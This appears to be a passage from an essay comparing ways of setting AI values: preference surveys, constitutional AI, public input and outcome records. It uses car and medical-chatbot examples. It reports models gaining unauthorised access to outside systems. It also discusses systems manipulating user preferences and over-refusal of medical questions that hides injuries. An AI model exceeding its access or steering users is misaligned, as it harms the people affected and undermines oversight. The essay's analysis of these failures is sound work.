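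Developers could try to satisfy the preferences that people would have if they were better informed. But addiction or getting used to bad conditions can also change preferences, and developers can't tell from the preferences alone which version the system should serve. A system that aimed to satisfy whatever its user currently wanted might also succeed by steering the user towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

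Pooling preferences can also hide harm to small groups. If most raters miss insults aimed at one such group, a model trained on their average judgement will probably produce those insults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, who also tend to know more about it. For a self-driving car, that would mean giving more weight to cyclists and pedestrians than to the early adopters drawn to the Moral Machine.

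They do accept learned scores for narrow systems whose work involves no "sharp practical or moral dilemmas", because people can usually say how they would trade one value against another there. Most driving involves no such dilemmas, but a forced-choice event is one by definition. So even if a reward learned from people's choices worked well for following distances and comfort, it could be a poor guide for choosing between the deer and the utility pole.

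Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to the role a system plays. A good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants and refuses to help anyone harm others. When neither option is clearly better, it helps the person understand both and leaves the decision to them.

This works better for an assistant than for a car, because a car cannot hand the decision back to its passengers in an eighth of a second. The "careful and competent driver" standard in British and UN rules is also based on a role, and it gives little guidance when protecting one person endangers another. The standard for a good assistant will have similar gaps when the assistant has to act on its own.

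### Written principles and public input

Developers can also write down the standards they want. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Unlike the previous version, which listed principles, it mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

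Giving an AI system the reasons for a rule helps in situations that the rule's writers did not foresee. Under Davnall's rule, for example, a car hits a child even when it could steer into a hedge with nobody near it. A system that also had the reasons for the rule could work out that they hardly apply there. Its behavior would be less predictable, however, because the outcome would depend on whether it assessed the hedge correctly. Firm rules for the gravest cases limit that risk, but the people who write them have to identify those cases in advance.

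Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that models can reliably apply principles by criticising themselves, citing studies in which language models struggled with subtle moral questions and with checking their own reasoning. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and models have since become much better at reasoning, so this objection is now weaker. A more serious objection is that a model might explain a principle perfectly and still not follow it.

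AI companies have also experimented with involving the public in writing principles for their models. In collective constitutional AI, members of the public propose principles and vote on them, and developers use the results to train a model. Unlike people choosing between two groups of victims in a moral survey, participants know that they are helping to set a policy, and they can suggest principles the organisers had not thought of.

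Voting on principles can hide the conflicts between them. Most people would probably approve both "put human safety first" and "do not kill animals needlessly", but these principles do not settle whether a car should accept a 5% chance of hitting a pole to save a deer. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" leave a chatbot's developers with the same problem when someone asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, since the answer could protect one person and endanger another. The organisers of a vote would have to ask about the trade-off itself.

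### When records of outcomes can guide a specification

Aviation and medicine rely heavily on evidence from real cases. Aviation investigators study accidents and near misses, and medical researchers compare patients who received different treatments. AI developers can do something similar because they can store records of what their models do.

Such records are a good guide if the event happens often, people can measure its harm and know how many times it could have happened, and the setting stays much the same. Deer strikes meet most of these conditions, at least for harm to people and cars, but nobody counts the swerves that end safely.

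AI companies have an advantage in counting how often something could have gone wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work after finding several cases in which the models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Anthropic confirmed four incidents and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million would be a misleadingly low rate, because these incidents could happen only when a model had internet access. Incidents should be counted against the number of real opportunities, as swerves should be. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, but even those contained only possible signs of access.

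The other conditions are harder for language models to meet. A company seldom learns what someone did with a chatbot's medical advice, so it cannot measure most of the harm or the benefit. Developers also replace their models often, and a new model may not make the same mistakes as the old one.

Outcome data are least useful for harms that have never happened. Suppose an AI system completes a million tasks without causing a disaster. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 disasters in the next billion tasks. This also assumes that later tasks and models resemble the earlier ones. A more capable model may be able to do damage that its predecessors could not, in which case their clean record is hardly evidence that it is safe. Airlines can learn from a crash and keep flying, but if a harm is large enough, data from its first occurrence come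 too late to help.

Developers can also misjudge common harms if the records leave some out. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The patients' heartbeats became more regular, but a randomised trial then found that those taking some of these drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

A chatbot's developers could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions about medicines, leading to 50 recorded injuries. The developers train it to refuse the riskiest 10,000 questions, and recorded injuries fall to 20. If 1% of those refusals led to an injury because the person lacked the information, there would be another 100 injuries missing from the company's records. The chatbot would look 60% safer, but total injuries would have risen from 50 to 120. A car whose planner gives an animal's death a score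 of 0 has a similar defect, because it can improve its score in ways that harm animals.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every alignment technique can fail under some conditions, which is why AI safety researchers increasingly favour combining several. How much this helps depends on whether the techniques fail in the same cases. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Opinion surveys and ordinary raters probably miss many of the same mistakes, since neither will catch one that only a specialist would notice. Outcome records could reveal some of those mistakes, but only after they have harmed someone.

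### What a defender of surveys could reply

A defender of surveys could accept all these criticisms and still point out that every alternative depends on somebody's values. Injury records don't establish how much weight injuries should get relative to other harms. If the public has no part in writing a model's principles, the company's staff will choose them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves treat stated preferences as information about what people care about, and want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its standards. Developers can't reach such an agreement without asking people what they think.

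Surveys can also cover situations for which no records exist. Before a new kind of AI system has harmed anyone, asking people about imagined cases may be the only way to find out which risks they would accept and in return for what. Waiting for real cases would mean exposing people to risks before asking whether they accept them.

This is a good reply on the questions of weights and consent, but it does not show that quick answers about unfamiliar risks are worth much. Risks from a new AI system are much harder to picture than those in Krügel and Uhl's experiment, which already confused more than half of the people who began it. Researchers would have to explain the AI risks at length and let people discuss them, as a citizens' assembly can.

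The survey questions would also have to match the decisions that developers make. A company could ask people how many harmless medical questions a chatbot should refuse to block one dangerous answer. Developers face a similar choice when they train the model, and people's answers would give them a number to use.
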